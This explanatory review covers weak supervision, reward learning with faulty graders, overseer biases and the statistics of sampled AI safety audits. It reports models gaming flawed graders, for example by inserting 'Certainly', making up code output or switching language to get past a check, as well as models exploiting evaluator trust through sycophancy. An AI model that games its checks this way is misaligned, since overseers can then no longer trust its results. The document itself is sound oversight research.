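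A student that copies a systematic error may still know the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 datasets.

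Bob's mistakes follow rules, because the researchers wanted plausible errors instead of random noise. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78. In another task, he decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never".

The researchers trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's rule, while one that had learned to recognise the truth would not. The best type of probe identified the correct answers with an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

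The models had therefore retained much of the correct information while giving wrong answers. The probes worked best in the middle layers, because in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. Results also varied by task, with the best type of probe recovering 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere but only 40% on a set of science questions.

Mallen and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had switched to Bob's rules, using only Alice's easy questions as a reference. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUC of 0.95. Later tests on similar models, described in the last section, gave much less consistent results.

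The experiment is easier than the real problem in two ways. The models saw correct answers for Alice during the same training, which may have strengthened their knowledge of the truth, whereas a student with only a flawed supervisor gets no such help. The mistakes are also clearly labeled, because Bob's name is always in the prompt. A human supervisor's blind spots are not labeled, so a developer must find questions on which the supervisor is reliable before training a probe. Mallen and colleagues suggest using easy questions, whose answers people can check.

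*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report this hidden knowledge, instead of reading it with a probe.

### When a mistake earns a reward

In the experiments so far, the supervisor's labels are fixed before the student trains on them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the ones it accepts, so the model can learn to produce more of the answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

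*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the grader different faults. With a perfect grader, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Grader's fault | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Moderate rate of random errors | Learns more slowly, ends about as well |
| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Learns more slowly, ends about as well |
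| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost no correct answers |

Systematic errors were therefore not always worse than random ones. When a grader wrongly rejects some answers, the model learns to avoid them but can still learn to add. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and another inserted repeated words that got past the language check. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. The grader that accepted rough answers soon accepted almost all of them, so the model had little reason to improve.

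The difference between "Certainly" and "python" came from the behaviour that went with each word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with it and then mostly did the sum properly, whereas models rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output.

The grader's initial error rate didn't predict the model's final performance. The researchers halved the range of rough answers that the grader accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct value. The grader then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because the one-sided errors taught it to guess consistently too high or too low.

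Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seem at first to find the opposite. They trained models to write short programs and reversed 10% of the test results. The Qwen3 8B model's final score was 0.884 with no errors, 0.852 when each test result had an independent chance of being wrong, and 0.883 when the errors reversed every result for a whole group of answers. Errors shared across a group apparently did less harm than independent ones, although some of these scores come from only two training runs.

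The explanation is that the model learns by comparing answers within a group. Reversing the whole group turns the lesson A into exactly −A. If this happens with probability p, the average lesson is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With p = 0.1, the training signal still has 80% of its full strength on average and points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so errors that were correlated within a group were still random over the course of training. The experiment therefore doesn't test a supervisor with a blind spot, who makes the same mistake every time.

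### Which mistakes human overseers are likely to make

People surely make both random and systematic mistakes. A tired person may misread an answer today and judge it correctly tomorrow, and errors like these should largely cancel out over many labels. Errors that most people make on the same kinds of answer are more dangerous.

One likely pattern is that overseers are right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. Burns and colleagues studied a related problem by training models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels on easy cases may therefore not make up for missing or unreliable labels on hard ones.

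Overseers may also trust the model too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reports two studies in which people checked answers from a model they knew was usually right. Simple forms of help gave no overall advantage, but in one study, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong. This suggests that some people had been accepting wrong answers because they had seen only one side. An overseer who always agrees with the model makes exactly the same mistakes, so the overseer's labels can't correct any of them.

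*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar habits among people who evaluated language models. Fluent, well-organised answers made them more trusting, and they often skimmed for keywords and missed contradictions. A model could learn to exploit these habits. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an example of a simple rule that models learn because it satisfies a flawed evaluator. It proposes training the model on a description of the evaluator, then describing an ideal evaluator when people use the model.

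AI judges have this problem too. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all their errors and was the most common error for every judge. Errors in this direction also did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, although those used much simpler graders.

Using several judges helps only with the errors they don't share. If three judges each independently accept 10% of bad answers, a majority vote accepts only 2.8%. If they all accept the same 10%, the vote accepts 10% too, and the judges never disagree about those answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of language models and notes that choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

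There is fairly strong evidence that human errors have patterns, but weaker evidence about how much of those patterns a student would learn. A direct test would be to train one student on people's labels and another on correct labels with the same number of errors added at random. The difference in the students' performance would measure the harm done by the pattern itself. For tasks with known answers, Burns and colleagues suggest getting suitable labels by having eight- or nine-year-old schoolchildren act as the weak supervisors.

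## Safety audits that sample prompts at random

An overseer who can't read everything a model writes can draw prompts at random and check the answers. If none of the answers is harmful, the overseer still has to estimate how often the model might fail on prompts outside the sample.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts in a large pool, and the overseer draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

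(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If a model answers a million such prompts a day, a failure rate at the bound would produce about 5,700 failures daily.

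Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out which claims a clean sample permits. Most of them compare two possibilities, a dangerous model with failure rate p and an acceptable one with half that rate. A clean sample multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 520, this is 0.073, so the odds fall by a factor of about 14. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed for each claim.

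| Claim | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a 95% upper bound | any | any | any | any |
| The odds of danger have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

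AdvBench has enough prompts to support the first four claims about a failure rate of one in 100, but only the first claim about rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a sample with no failures can't halve the odds that the failure rate is one in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare, but leaves open whether any particular catastrophic harm is that rare.

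Kaur also argues that an audit with no failures can be stronger evidence than an audit with one. That is true for a failure rate of 1% and 520 prompts, but in that case a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable. The dangerous model should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so one failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by about 7. The failure also proves that the model can produce the harm, a possibility that an audit with no failures cannot rule out.

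These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The prompts are approximately independent trials. An expert who tries 100 attacks, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.
- The scoring rule is fixed, and the bound covers only the failures it detects. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound on the true rate roughly doubles.
- The prompts represent those the model will receive. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.
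- The model behaves the same way during the test as afterwards.

### Prompts that come in groups

The independence assumption is doubtful for AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of its prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set.

The usual correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of m prompts it is

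design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 520 prompts were 20 on each of 26 topics, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 520 prompts would then carry as much information about the average as 520 / 6.7, or about 78, independent ones. Putting 78 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to about 3.8%, or one in 26.

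This is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each topic's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution. This model gives a bound of about 2.0% in this example. If each topic instead either never fails or fails on about a third of its prompts, the bound is 3.5% at the same correlation. The overseer therefore needs to know how failures are spread over topics as well as how strongly they are correlated.

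Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a related correction from the social sciences to tests of language models. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average, then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If related questions tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

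Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which asks each school mathematics question in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28, so 0.3 is a plausible value for closely related prompts.

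Later measurements of the correlation within groups vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation was about 0.9, so thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro by its 14 broad subjects and measured the correlation of differences between two models' scores. The median was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of 1.9. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that grouping by prompt made practically no difference in a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, because few prompts appeared more than once.

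None of these studies measured safety failures. An overseer also can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no failures, because when every score is the same, each term in Miller's formula is zero, and so is the standard error. The overseer has to take the correlation from a test that did produce failures, perhaps on an earlier model.

### Two models that fail equally often

Suppose a pool covers 100 equally common topics. One model fails on 1% of prompts scattered at random, and another fails on every prompt about a single topic. For both models, a random sample of 100 prompts includes at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Clustering doesn't change this probability because the overseer draws each prompt independently.

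If the overseer instead picks five topics at random and writes 20 prompts on each, the chance of finding a failure is still 63% for the first model but only 5% for the second.

The two models also behave very differently in use. Someone who asks ten questions about the bad topic gets ten failures from the second model, but has only about a 10% chance of getting any from the first. If the topic is how to make nerve agents, the few people who ask include those the safeguard is meant to stop. The average failure rate doesn't show this difference, just as a supervisor's accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes are systematic.

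Once the overseer has found a failure, testing only 20 more prompts on the same topic can usually distinguish the two models. The second model fails all 20, while the first passes all 20 about 82% of the time.

### Sampling every topic

*Stratified sampling* divides the pool into groups and draws some prompts from each. With one prompt from each of the 100 topics, the overseer is certain to catch the second model and still has about a 63% chance of catching the first. If the 26 topics in the earlier example are the only ones that matter, and they matter equally, a clean result from a stratified sample supports the 0.57% bound on the average however strongly failures cluster. The wider bounds apply when the 26 topics are a sample from a larger set.

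A clean average result is much weaker evidence about each topic. If a model passes all twenty prompts on one topic, the upper bound on its failure rate for that topic is still 13.9%. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 299 clean prompts per topic, or 7,774 for all 26. The overseer also has to choose the right topics, since a model that fails only on nerve agents could easily pass a few prompts drawn from a broad category such as "chemistry".

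Even fairly crude prompt categories can reveal differences between models that an average hides. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a quarter of whose prompts ask for copyrighted text. They predicted withheld results better with separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests than with a single score for each model's tendency to refuse. Scores for direct requests had a correlation of 0.79 with scores for embedded requests, but only 0.45 with scores for copyright requests. The researchers suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, so two models with the same HarmBench average may have different weaknesses.

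If the overseer samples some topics more heavily than others, the raw failure rate no longer estimates the rate for the pool. Suppose prompts about weapons make up 1% of the pool, and the overseer checks 500 of them and 500 others. The model fails on 50 of the weapons prompts and five of the rest. The raw rate is 5.5%, but weighting each group by its share of the pool gives

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%

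The same correction works for individual items, with each item weighted by the reciprocal of its group's sampling fraction. In one case in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the sample contains 1% of the unsafe items and half of the ordinary safe ones, so each unsafe item has a weight of 100 and each ordinary safe item has a weight of 2.

The extra weapons prompts make the average less precise. Its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for 1,000 prompts drawn at random. But a random sample of that size would contain only about ten weapons prompts, far too few to show that the model fails on a tenth of such prompts.

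Weighting also requires deciding which pool of requests matters. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass or fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also more common, so the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These estimates help predict how often users will see a failure, but they are a poor basis for judging catastrophic harms because a request that almost nobody makes gets almost no weight. The researchers therefore want benchmarks to account for severity too.

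### Asking the same prompt many times

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that passes once may fail on another try. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts, three times each. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. A small subset of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times.

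Broadwater then sampled each prompt between 20 and 100 times, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 samples. Three samples are too few because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three. It still has an 8% chance of passing 50 times in a row.

Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk, but a larger follow-up shows that this depends on how risk is defined. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.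 A few samples per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe answers, but not to find out which prompts can fail.

Some of the additional failures may be mistakes by the automated judge. A person who checked 200 answers agreed with about 81% of the judge's failure verdicts. One wrong verdict in 150 is enough to count a prompt as failing, so repeated sampling makes false alarms more likely.

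The two goals therefore call for different ways of spending the same budget. Suppose the overseer can afford T answers and takes K of them from each prompt. It follows from Miller's analysis that the variance of the estimated average is

(K × B + W) / T

where B is the variance between prompts' failure rates and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. The variance grows with K, so the average is most precise with one answer from each of T different prompts. To find prompts that fail occasionally, the overseer has to ask the same ones again.

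Test reports don't always make clear whether they give the rate of harmful responses per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in four of 328 cases, or 1.2%. Each case was a prompt to which Anthropic sampled five responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

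### Looking where failures are likely

*Targeted sampling* spends more of the budget on prompts that seem likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-sample results, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and ranked the 4,923 prompts that had not yet failed. Of these, 790 failed at least once in the longer run. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of those failing prompts, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For a Gemma model, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the failing prompts.

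For Qwen, a much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity in meaning to known failures, found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier. Failures evidently tend to be similar in meaning to other failures, which supports testing related prompts after finding one. But about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top-ranked tenth of prompts, so finding no failures in that tenth would not have shown that the rest were safe.

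Finding failures and estimating their rate can also require different selection rules. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 12 such rules with random sampling on models that classify computer code. Selecting inputs by the model's uncertainty was effective at finding errors early, while selecting them by its internal representations was more reliable for estimating accuracy. The results varied considerably between tasks and models.

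About 41% of the prompts in Qwen's top tenth failed in the longer run, compared with 16% of all prompts that had passed the first run. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among selected prompts as the rate for the whole population. If the overseer tests only the top tenth, reweighting can't correct the figure, because the other prompts had no chance of selection. An overseer who wants to search for failures and also get a valid average can give every prompt some known chance of selection, with a higher chance for riskier prompts, then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances.

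Researchers use the same idea to estimate the chance of very rare answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. To avoid drawing that many, they sample from a deliberately unsafe model and reweight its answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that such estimates are unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight, and that they can miss failures that the original model produces but the altered one rarely does.
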